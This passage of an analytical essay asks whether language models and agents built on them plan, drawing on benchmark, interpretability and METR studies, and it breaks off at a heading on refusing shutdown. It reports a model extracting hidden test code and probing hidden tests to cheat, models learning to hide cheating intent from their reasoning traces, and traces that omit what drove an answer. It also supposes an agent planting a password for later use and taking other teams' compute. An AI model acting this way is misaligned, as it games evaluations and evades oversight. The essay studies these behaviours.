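The rabbit poem may also follow a plan that isn't the model's own, as with the business plan in Carlsmith's example. A model that has learned from millions of poems may represent a likely ending because human poets have endings in mind, and then write what a poet with that ending in mind would write.

On the other hand, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to meet Carlsmith's standard, which depends on prediction. If we assume the model is trying to end its line with a certain word, we can predict that changing the word will change the line, and roughly how. So it is reasonable to call this planning in a weak sense within the couplet. The objective is a line that rhymes and makes sense, the world model covers words, and the planning horizon is less than ten words.

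Nobody has shown that the model compares possible endings by how well they would turn out, so this is not yet the full pattern. Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit", but it may have used "rabbit" only because the mention of a carrot made that word more likely. To show a comparison, researchers would need to find something like a prediction of how good a line ending in "rabbit" would be, lower that prediction, and see the model switch to "habit".

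The kind of training probably matters too. In pretraining, if a model gives "an" too little probability, it still receives the correct "an" from the original text before predicting the next word, so the mistake doesn't carry forward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, even if it wrote "a" when it needed "an", and the reward depends on the outcome. More importantly, reinforcement learning selects words for their results, which creates pressure for the model to represent those results.

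### What is unknown about the largest models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the most capable ones. Hanna and Ameisen studied feature circuits in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Ma and Rui tested models of up to 70 billion. This is partly because researchers outside AI companies can't look inside models whose weights are secret, and few of the networks needed to extract features exist for large open models. The companies can study their own models, but others have to rely on what they choose to publish.

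We don't know how to extrapolate from the existing results. Planning for "an" improved steadily with size within one family. But the rhyme at the line break had a strong effect in Gemma-3-27B and almost none in a Llama model more than twice its size or in the smaller Gemma-3 models. Size isn't the only thing that matters, and Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes Gemma's design or training.

Researchers also don't know whether the same methods would find a longer plan. A rhyme is easy to look for because researchers know where it will appear and can list the words that would fit. A plan to gain access to a computer system might involve many sentences and no particular word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of a whole action, such as refusing a request or making a certain suggestion, rather than of a single token. Researchers would first have to find what represents the action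 inside the model, and few have tried this.

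## Do language models plan when they reason in writing?

Latent planning has to fit inside a model's internal states. A model that writes before it answers has more room to plan, because the text it has already written becomes input for what it writes next. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train *reasoning models*, which may write thousands of words of working, called a *reasoning trace*, before answering.

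Suppose block A sits on block B, and block C stands beside them on a table. The model has to get B onto C, moving one uncovered block at a time. An invented trace might go like this:

| Line of the trace | Part of the definition |
|---|---|
| I need B on top of C. | Objective |
| B can't move yet, because A is on it. | World model, applied to the present situation |
| I could put A on C. | Possible action |
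| Then A would cover C, and I'd have to move it again. | Predicted outcome |
| That takes three moves in all. Go back. | Rating the outcome, then backtracking |
| Put A on the table instead. Then B and C are both clear. | Another action and its predicted outcome |
| That takes two moves, so I'll do that. | Choice between the outcomes |

When a model reasons in writing about how to rearrange blocks, its trace appears to contain every part of planning except execution, since something else has to move the blocks. It even appears to compare outcomes, which nobody has shown a model doing internally when it writes a couplet. But the model could be reciting the solution to a puzzle it has met many times, or it could have settled on the answer internally and written reasoning that had no effect on it. Researchers can use unfamiliar problems to test whether the model is reciting. To find out whether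 the reasoning affects the answer, they need to experiment on the trace itself.

### Familiar puzzles with unfamiliar names

The dispute over whether language models can plan began with puzzles much like this one. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) took its puzzles from competitions for *classical planners*, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. The main test has 600 problems from a domain called Blocksworld, with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. The model reads the rules and a solved example in English, and a program checks whether the model's plan works.

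OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them. It was no better at predicting where the blocks would end up after a given series of moves (31.8%), so it seems to have lacked a reliable model of even this small world. In an easier test, GPT-4 saw a problem with its solution and then had to solve the same problem with the goals listed in a different order. Repeating the solution would have been enough, but GPT-4 failed almost a quarter of the time.

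Names such as "block" and "stack" let a model draw on its training text, so Valmeekam and colleagues made versions that replace them with misleading words or random strings. The rules stay the same, and a classical planner does equally well on every version, but language models did worse when the names were replaced. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best ordinary model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain problems, but no ordinary model reached 5% on the version with misleading words. GPT-4 solved only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the words back.

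Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who worked on both studies, and his colleagues argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models cannot plan by themselves. In their view, the models retrieve approximate knowledge, which makes them useful for suggesting plans that a separate program then checks.

The disguise alone doesn't prove this, because a person would also plan badly if every verb in the rules had a misleading meaning. A newer benchmark, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), gives objects random names but keeps the action names, on the grounds that scrambling those would test symbol manipulation instead of planning in ordinary language. But GPT-4 failed even with a translation in the prompt, which is hard to explain if it could work from the rules.

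### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. In Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 94% of the plain problems and 52% of those in a disguised version.

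The model was much less reliable on larger problems. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved only 23.6% of problems with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, even with the familiar names. They also made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a goal that no plan could achieve. The model recognised 27 of these as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. If it had checked the predicted result of each plan against the goal, it should have noticed that none of them worked.

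### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple made a more general case against reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 8 take 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too.

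On the easiest puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero too. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models started writing less, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles may be rare on the web, so models may have seen few examples.

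*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, argues that much of this was due to the design of the tests. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a boat for three can't get six or more pairs across. Models also sometimes stopped listing moves and wrote that they wanted to keep the answer short. Even a very accurate model would often make a mistake in a long list. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9999 and never corrects itself, its chance of a perfect list is about 37%. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, nearly all the attempts succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

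The objection about the impossible puzzles is clearly right, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them in a revised version. The objection about length is weaker. With 8 disks, models typically made their first illegal move around move 40 of 255, long before they ran out of space. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

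The length of a solution is a poor measure of how much planning it takes. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives every move, and the hard part is keeping track of the disks for hundreds of steps. A model that loses track has a fault in its execution or its world model, but it may still be able to compare options. Lawsen's result doesn't show planning either, because writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise that a model could do from memory.

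### Competing with classical planners

Later models have done much better on long plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with newer models, compared language models with three classical planners, two of which were winners at the most recent planning competition. It used 45 new tasks in each of eight domains. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, while *PlanBench* used at most five. The models received the rules in the formal language that classical planners use and could not use tools. A program checked every plan. In the disguised versions of the tasks, random strings replaced all the names.

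| Test | Model | Solved with familiar names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PlanBench*, small Blocksworld problems | GPT-4 | 34% | 4% |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 1% |
| | o1-preview | 98% | 53% (misleading words), 37% (random strings) |
| Corrêa and colleagues, eight domains | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 0% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 26% |
| | GPT-5 | 57% | 42% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 64% |
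| | Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 65% | 65% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 plain tasks, and the best classical planner solved 234. Gemini solved 231 when the names were disguised. Other models' scores fell more, but none of the reasoning models failed completely, whereas ordinary models had on *PlanBench*. One of GPT-5's valid plans, for operating a lift, had 1,729 steps. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan at all.

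The results varied a lot between domains. Gemini did best in domains where the same few actions repeat, but it solved only 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, while the best classical planner solved 22. It also used far more computing power than the classical planners, each of which ran on a single processor core.

In its reasoning traces, Gemini often recognised four of the disguised domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from their structure, but it never identified the other four. Disguising the tasks reduced the number it solved by seven in each group. If it depended on recognising a domain, the drop should have been larger in the group it never identified. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that Gemini's ability goes beyond recalling known domains.

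### Search or a remembered method?

A model can solve a new puzzle with a remembered method, without comparing many plans. For example, to put one buried block on another, it can clear everything off both and then stack them. It still has to work out which blocks are in the way and keep track of what it has moved.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tried to find out how Google's Gemini 3 Pro solves such puzzles. They designed Blocksworld problems whose shortest solution they could calculate. If *n* blocks have to form a new tower and *d*(*b*) blocks lie on top of block *b*, the shortest plan has

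$$C = \sum_b 2\,d(b) + 2(n-1)$$

steps, because each covering block needs two steps to clear and each block after the first needs two more to stack. For two blocks buried under seven and three others, that is 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 steps.

Bohnet and colleagues disguised the problems by rewriting the towers as branches of an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or stacking. Gemini found shortest plans for some problems in which more than 100 blocks had to form the new tower. In the graph version, it began to fail at about 90 blocks and failed consistently after 150. LAMA, one of the classical planners that Corrêa and colleagues used, failed or produced longer and longer plans beyond about 25 blocks. Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini's successful plans as tracking the optimum, but they also report that it solved about 58% of these problems and only 21% with the shortest possible plan.

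Gemini used about 47 tokens of reasoning per step in its successful plans, regardless of their length. A system that tried many combinations of moves would need far more reasoning per step on longer problems. The constant rate suggests that the model followed a procedure and simulated each step. In problems where each tower contained two blocks that the model had to move, handling them one at a time no longer gave the shortest plan. Gemini succeeded about as often on these problems, but its plans were 25% to 35% too long. It seems to have fallen back on a cruder method instead of searching for a better one.

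The reasoning traces in Apple's study look more like search. On puzzles of moderate size, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually wrote out several wrong solutions before it found the right one. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most tokens on the River Crossing puzzles with the fewest solutions, and it also failed those most often. So reasoning models probably both search and apply known methods, but they do better where a known method fits.

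Small models seem to be especially weak at judging which goals are possible. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about parts of planning, such as whether an action is possible now or whether a goal can be reached at all. The results fitted a statistical model in which handling immediate steps and judging what is reachable are separate abilities, and the chance of a correct answer is the probability of success at one multiplied by the probability of success at the other. For example, a language model with a 0.8 chance of getting the immediate steps right and a 0.3 chance of judging correctly what is reachable would answer correctly 24% of the time, and perfecting the immediate steps would raise this only to 30%. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the handling of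 immediate steps but did little for judgements about what is reachable.

Under Carlsmith's definition, a system can use a remembered method and still count as planning. A model that applies such a method to a new arrangement and tracks what each step will change is planning, at least in a weak sense. But we can't count on it to find a good plan when the methods it remembers don't fit the problem.

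### Does the written plan drive the answer?

A trace shows how a model reached its answer only if the trace is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what caused the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions, such as a suggestion that an expert favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but its trace usually gave other reasons and didn't mention the hint.

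A trace can leave out a cause of the model's answer and still contain working that the answer depends on. Researchers can test for this by editing the trace. In the example with three blocks, they could replace "Then A would cover C" with "Then B could still go onto C" and let the model continue. If it now puts A on C, its answer depends on the written prediction. If it still puts A on the table, either it corrected for the error or its answer didn't depend on the trace. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic made similar edits to the reasoning of earlier models, cutting it short or inserting errors. The effect on the answer varied widely from task to task.

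Models probably rely on what they write when they solve hard planning problems, since Apple's comparison showed a clear advantage for reasoning at moderate difficulty. The steady use of tokens in Blocksworld also supports this. These results show that writing helps, but not that every sentence means what it appears to mean.

Models can also hold relevant information that they don't express. Huang and colleagues trained a probe on their models' internal states to tell whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' stated judgements were right 50% of the time. This is only grade 1 evidence, but it suggests that a model's written judgement can fail to reflect what it has computed.

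Outsiders often can't read a model's whole reasoning trace. OpenAI kept o1's traces secret, and Bohnet and colleagues note that Google's public interface gives only a high-level summary of Gemini's. This weakens the evidence that Gemini failed to recognise four of the disguised domains, because it could have recognised them without any sign of it in the available text.

Developers can make traces less informative by training on them. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without writing the intention. In 2026, Anthropic found that its models' internal states contained words the models had not written, such as "manipulation", which also suggests that a trace can be incomplete.

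A written plan is good evidence of planning if the task is new to the model and editing an outcome predicted in the plan changes what the model does. The absence of a plan from a trace is much weaker evidence that the model has none, especially if the plan is short. A model that needs writing to plan dozens of unfamiliar steps will have trouble keeping that plan out of its full trace, unless it has learned to disguise what it writes. But it might not need to write down a short plan, such as leaving one fact out of a report so that a reader makes a certain decision.

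## Do agents built on language models meet the condition?

A reasoning model can work out which block to move but can't move it on its own. In a scaffolded agent, a program carries out the model's commands and reports the results back to the model. Carlsmith's definition covers executing plans as well as making them, so the model and its scaffold together are a better candidate for a planner than the model alone.

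### Fixing one fault

Suppose an online shop's checkout crashes whenever a voucher makes every item in an order free, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. An invented run might go like this:

| Step | What happens | Part of the definition | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The developer asks the agent to stop the crashes and keep all the shop's automatic tests passing | Objective | The developer, through the scaffold |
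| Written plan | The model proposes to reproduce the crash and then correct the voucher code, where it expects the fault to be | Plan based on a world model | The model |
| Tool call | The model writes a command that places a free order, and the scaffold runs it | Execution | The model chooses, the scaffold acts |
| Result | An error message shows a division by zero in the code for delivery charges | New information for the world model | The shop's software, through the scaffold |
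| Revised plan | The code divides the delivery charge among the items by price, and every price is zero. Skipping this step would stop the crash but make delivery free. Dividing the charge equally would keep it, so the model chooses that | Predicted outcomes and a choice between them | The model |
| Stop | The model makes the change, the tests pass, and it writes that it has finished | Checking the outcome against the objective | The model judges, the scaffold ends the run |

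The scaffold has no representation of the shop and doesn't rate outcomes. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical agent of this kind, which can search the web, read web pages and run Python code. A run ends when the model writes an answer instead of a command or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

But the scaffold does affect whether the system counts as a planner. It lets the model's output change the shop's code, and then lets the model read what the change did. Without the scaffold, the model would only write a suggested fix, and the developer would decide what to do with it.

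The planning is clearest in the revised plan, where the model predicts the results of two fixes and picks one. The finished code alone doesn't show this planning, because the agent could have reached the same repair by trying the first fix, seeing a test fail and trying the second.

### Can a whole plan when its parts don't?

Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with separate systems. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. Another generates plans with high predicted earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into tasks for other systems.

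Suppose the generator proposes three plans. Cutting prices would earn $40 million, buying a rival would earn $70 million, and hiding a fault in a product would earn $90 million. The third system predicts that the judges would approve of the first two and reject the last, so the company buys the rival. Together the systems plan to maximise earnings within the law and ethics, though none of them has that goal on its own.

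If the company removes the third system, the others will choose to hide the fault, even though none of them has changed. The objective depends on how the parts are connected, so researchers could examine every part separately and still miss it. They would also have to look at what the parts send each other. In agents built on language models, these messages are mostly text, which is easier to read than activations.

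The company in Carlsmith's example designed its systems to plan together, but he thinks complex interactions between modules could also produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. People can do some of the modules' jobs, such as judging whether a plan is ethical, and this may be a useful check. He expects companies to feel pressure to automate these jobs too as people increasingly slow the systems down. Human review may also make no difference if the reviewer approves everything.

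The agent that fixed the checkout is a less extreme case, because a single language model did nearly all the predicting, generating and choosing. An early version of Deng and colleagues' agent is closer to Carlsmith's company. It used separately prompted models to interpret the user's request, summarise progress and reflect on plans, and another model to decide which of them to call.

### Borrowed goals and borrowed plans

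Under Carlsmith's definition, a working checkout can be the agent's objective as well as the developer's, because the definition depends on which criteria guide the choice of actions, not on where the criteria came from. Similarly, an employee who flies to San Francisco because her manager told her to still has to plan the trip.

However, a written instruction is only weak evidence of an agent's objective. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The model was told to solve the tasks within certain rules, but the objective "get a good score" predicts this behaviour better. METR thinks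 the wording of a scaffold's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so an agent's objective may come partly from the user, partly from the scaffold and partly from training.

The objective also doesn't have to outlast the task, since Carlsmith doesn't require a planner to pursue anything between tasks. But a short-lived objective limits what an agent could gain from power, because resources that only become useful next month won't help it finish today's task.

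Executing someone else's plan is a harder case. If a senior engineer tells the agent to open a certain file, replace line 40 and run the tests, a ten-line script could do the same job without predicting any outcomes. If the engineer only tells it to divide the delivery charge equally, the agent has to work out how, so it may plan the details while taking the overall plan from the engineer. One test is to put a mistake in the plan, such as a step that would break refunds. A planner with the objective of keeping refunds working should notice and depart from the plan, unless it also has an objective of following instructions exactly. Whether the instructions are detailed or general, the engineer and the agent together make and execute a plan, much like the parts of Carlsmith's company.

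### Beliefs and desires in a text file

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini go further and argue that some agents built on language models plausibly have beliefs and desires. They discuss agents whose scaffold keeps files of ordinary sentences about the agent's observations, beliefs, desires and plans. The model uses these sentences to write its next plan.

Their argument draws on several theories of mind, which course slides from Sorbonne Université list as representationalism, dispositionalism, interpretationism and functionalism. Suppose the checkout agent's file contains the sentence "The fault is in the delivery code". A representationalist would call this a belief if it is a stored representation that influences behaviour in the right way. A dispositionalist would say the agent has the belief if it tends to act as though the sentence were true. An interpretationist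 would ask whether attributing the belief makes the best sense of what the agent does, and a functionalist would ask whether some state of the agent plays the role that beliefs play in us. The agent seems to meet all four standards fairly well. If we changed the sentence to "The fault is in the voucher code", it would probably search there instead.

According to a summary by OwnYourAI, the philosopher Bradley objects that this treats the language model as a black box. If we replaced the model with a machine like Block's, which looks up every response, the agent would behave the same way. Such a machine intuitively has no beliefs or desires, so behaviour can't be enough, and we need to know how the model works inside. Bradley also argues that the "Reality Requirement", which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use to avoid attributing minds to fictional characters, is either false or may exclude language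 agents as well.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also infer from beliefs and desires that some AI systems may be capable of well-being. *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025) objects that the leading theories of well-being don't imply this. That objection could be right even if the agents do plan. HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?* reports that Goldstein himself is unsure whether today's AI has beliefs and desires of its own.

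Carlsmith's standard doesn't require us to settle this, so Bradley's objection is more of a problem for claims about minds than for predictions about behaviour. The objection does raise a practical risk that the model might act on something other than its files. Researchers can check this by editing the files and seeing whether the agent's actions change to match.

### Are agents only reacting?

Deng and colleagues argue that the usual way of building agents produces a "reactive policy" with extra computation. They describe such an agent by

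$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_z p(a \mid s, z)\,p(z \mid s),$$

where *s* is the agent's view of its situation, *z* is the reasoning it writes and *a* is its action. Developers train the whole thing for success and hope that planning will emerge somewhere in *z*. In Deng and colleagues' view, *z* lacks what a plan needs, such as predicted future states and a fallback if something goes wrong.

The formula describes anything that thinks before it acts, including a person arranging a trip, so it doesn't show that an agent fails to plan. Whether the agent plans depends on what *z* contains and whether the action depends on *z*. In the checkout example, *z* contained two predicted outcomes and a comparison. The Sokoban network learned to plan without a separate planner.

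Deng and colleagues built an alternative that makes planning explicit. At each turn, their model decides whether to make a new plan. If so, it writes down the current state, a proposed action, the state it predicts will follow, and so on, before acting. Their 30-billion-parameter version scored an average of 71.3% on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data analysis and web research. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than 20 times larger, scored 73.2% with the same tools. When two 8-billion-parameter models were given equal amounts of reinforcement learning, the one with explicit planning scored 56.2% and the ordinary one 47.6%. The planning model also wrote about a third less.

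This is reasonable evidence that structure makes small agents more efficient, but weak evidence that ordinary agents don't plan. When Deng and colleagues replaced the explicit predictions in the larger model's training data with unstructured text, its score before reinforcement learning fell only from 66.6% to 65.2%. Training on a teacher model's ordinary reasoning gave 65.3%. With 990 test runs, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Removing the free-form reasoning while keeping the structured plans lowered the score much more, to 46.8%.

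The training data also counts against the strong claim. Deng and colleagues created the data by collecting reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.2, an ordinary model of the kind they criticise, and having a language model reconstruct the plans from it. The second model may have added some of the predictions, but Deng and colleagues chose this method because the ordinary reasoning already contained useful information about planning.

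Even the agent that Deng and colleagues built to plan rarely looked far ahead. After reinforcement learning, about 15% of its turns included a plan of two or more steps, up from about 5%. Another 14% had no plan, so most turns had a plan of a single step. However, one step can cover several actions. They also kept plans for web research short because web pages are unpredictable. They didn't test how often the predicted states came true, which would have been a more direct test of the agent's world model.

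### How long a task can agents finish?

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of what agents can do on long tasks. METR has skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 16 hours and β = 1, an agent should succeed at half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 4-hour tasks.

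METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The people timed for comparison are also new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. The result also doesn't carry over to every kind of work. METR (2026) reported in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

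METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on an account in *The Information*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

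Before this update, METR described any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable. To find the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and its earlier set was running out of them. That set had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

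The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might reduce the best models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol's result also depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts where it cheated. The new set includes much longer tasks, which should ease the shortage of long tasks but won't necessarily fix the other problems.

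Agents do much worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in their favour. He estimates that extrapolating from METR's chart gives a figure 33 times as long. Part of the gap may come from how people estimate task lengths, since OpenAI's researchers know their own projects and would finish METR's tasks faster than newcomers would. But real tasks are also vaguer and harder to check.

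If an agent were equally likely to make a mistake at every moment, and every mistake were fatal, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate. A rate of 46% would fall to 21%, but OpenAI measured 35%. In March, the rate fell from 23% to 13%, while squaring would have given 5%. So the failures don't seem to come from fatal mistakes that are equally likely at every moment. Agents may recover from many of their mistakes, or they may be well suited to some long tasks. METR found something like the second with GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

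### Feedback can replace foresight

An agent's ability to finish a week's work does not prove that it is planning. Carlsmith warned against this kind of inference in 2021, because people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. One might have expected writing complex code to need high-level planning, for example, but it was unclear whether the models that wrote code did any.

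Suppose a task consists of 20 choices, each with four options, only one of which is right. An agent that can't predict anything but finds out at once whether each choice was right will need an average of 2.5 attempts per choice, or 50 in all. If it gets only one try and learns the result at the end, its chance of success is about one in a trillion. So an agent may need a lot of foresight for a task with no feedback until the end, but none for an equally long task with frequent feedback.

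In software, error messages and automatic tests quickly show whether a change worked. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent needs to remember what it has tried, but it doesn't have to foresee the tenth problem while working on the first. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises the tasks as unrealistic and quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of them are "punishing". His conclusion that we learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark seems too strong, since it does show that newer agents can do harder software tasks than older ones. But an agent has less need to predict its mistakes when it can recover from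 them.

Agents do worse where feedback is slow or unclear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, which mostly means reacting to events, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run the company's models. These results fit the view that agents rely on feedback. But reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check success, so the agents may be bad at judgement because they have had little training in it, rather than because they lack foresight.

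Some evidence suggests that these agents have foresight. METR says that agents usually take fewer actions than people do, partly because they can often write working code in one attempt. Blind trial and error would take more actions. But a model may also write the code in one attempt because it has seen thousands of similar programs.

Without written reasoning, the best models manage much shorter tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without written reasoning. This estimate comes from a different set of tasks, so we can't compare it exactly with a working week. It still suggests that an agent on a week-long task probably makes many shorter plans, and connects them using its notes and the results of its actions, rather than planning the whole task internally at once.

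A more informative experiment would withhold feedback. In the checkout example, the developer could let the agent read and change the code but not run tests until it submitted its work. If the agent still chose the fix that kept the delivery charge, it would have had to predict the result or recall a similar case. Repeating the experiment with unusual software would make recall less likely.

### Within one task and across many

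Within a task, the best agents built on language models probably meet Carlsmith's definition. Their models can solve unfamiliar planning problems in writing, and their scaffolds turn the chosen steps into actions. When an agent is debugging code and an error message shows that the fault isn't where it was looking, we can roughly predict what it will do next by assuming that it wants the tests to pass and understands the code. The planner is the whole agent, because the model does most of the planning and the scaffold makes execution possible. How far ahead the agent plans is much less certain, and the length of the tasks it finishes is a poor guide.

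To plan across tasks, an agent would have to choose something in one task for the sake of a later one. For example, the checkout agent might take extra time to leave itself a password that it didn't need for this repair but expected to need next week. A standard scaffold gives it little reason to do so, because the next run starts with a new instruction and no record of the last one. METR's measurements can't show whether agents would do it anyway, because METR runs each attempt independently, so even a time horizon of a year would only describe performance on single tasks.

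This limit comes largely from the scaffold, so developers can remove it without retraining the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's language agents already keep their goals and plans in files. If a company let such an agent keep its files between jobs and gave it a standing instruction such as "increase sales", the agent would have most of what it needs to plan across tasks. A model could also carry an objective from run to run without files if training had given it a preference that reappears whenever it starts. Resetting the scaffold after every repair would not remove that preference.

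## Do systems that plan also seek power?

If planning leads to power-seeking in the way Carlsmith describes, we would expect a system to seek power when that serves its objective and stop when it no longer does. Suppose an agent takes computing credits from another team to finish a job. We would expect it to leave those credits alone if it had enough of its own. We would also expect agents that plan better to take the credits more often when that helps finish the job, if they have the same objectives and don't foresee getting caught.

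Behaviour that looks like power-seeking can have other causes. A language model may be imitating stories about rogue machines, doing what its prompt seems to ask, or repeating a habit that training rewarded. Experiments can help separate these explanations, because each one predicts that different changes will affect the behaviour.

| Explanation | What should change the behaviour | What should matter little |
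|---|---|---|
| Planning | Whether power would help with the objective | How dramatic the situation sounds |
| Imitation of stories | How closely the situation resembles a story | Whether power would help |
| Obedience to the prompt | What the prompt asks for or forbids | Whether power would help, once the prompt is clear |
| Habit from training | How closely the situation resembles training | Whether the habit is useful this time |

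Several of these can be true at once. For example, a planner's objective might be to obey its prompt, and training might have rewarded the planning.

### Boxes and ramps

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI agents that learned to play hide-and-seek against each other through standard reinforcement learning, without stories or prompts. Their strategies went through six phases, each of which pressured the opposing team to adapt. For instance, the agents learned to build shelters from movable boxes, and then learned to use ramps to get over obstacles.

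These agents learned to take control of useful objects, but nobody has shown that they plan. They practised with boxes and ramps throughout training, so a stored solution could explain what they did. If they don't plan, they refute the claim that only planners seek power, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on that claim.

One could test the agents by freezing their networks and putting them in a room that is already sealed, where boxes are useless. An agent with a simple habit would probably gather the boxes anyway. An agent that ignored them might be planning, or might have learned a habit with more conditions, like that of the fox squirrels that adjust how carefully they bury a nut.

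### Refusing to shut down

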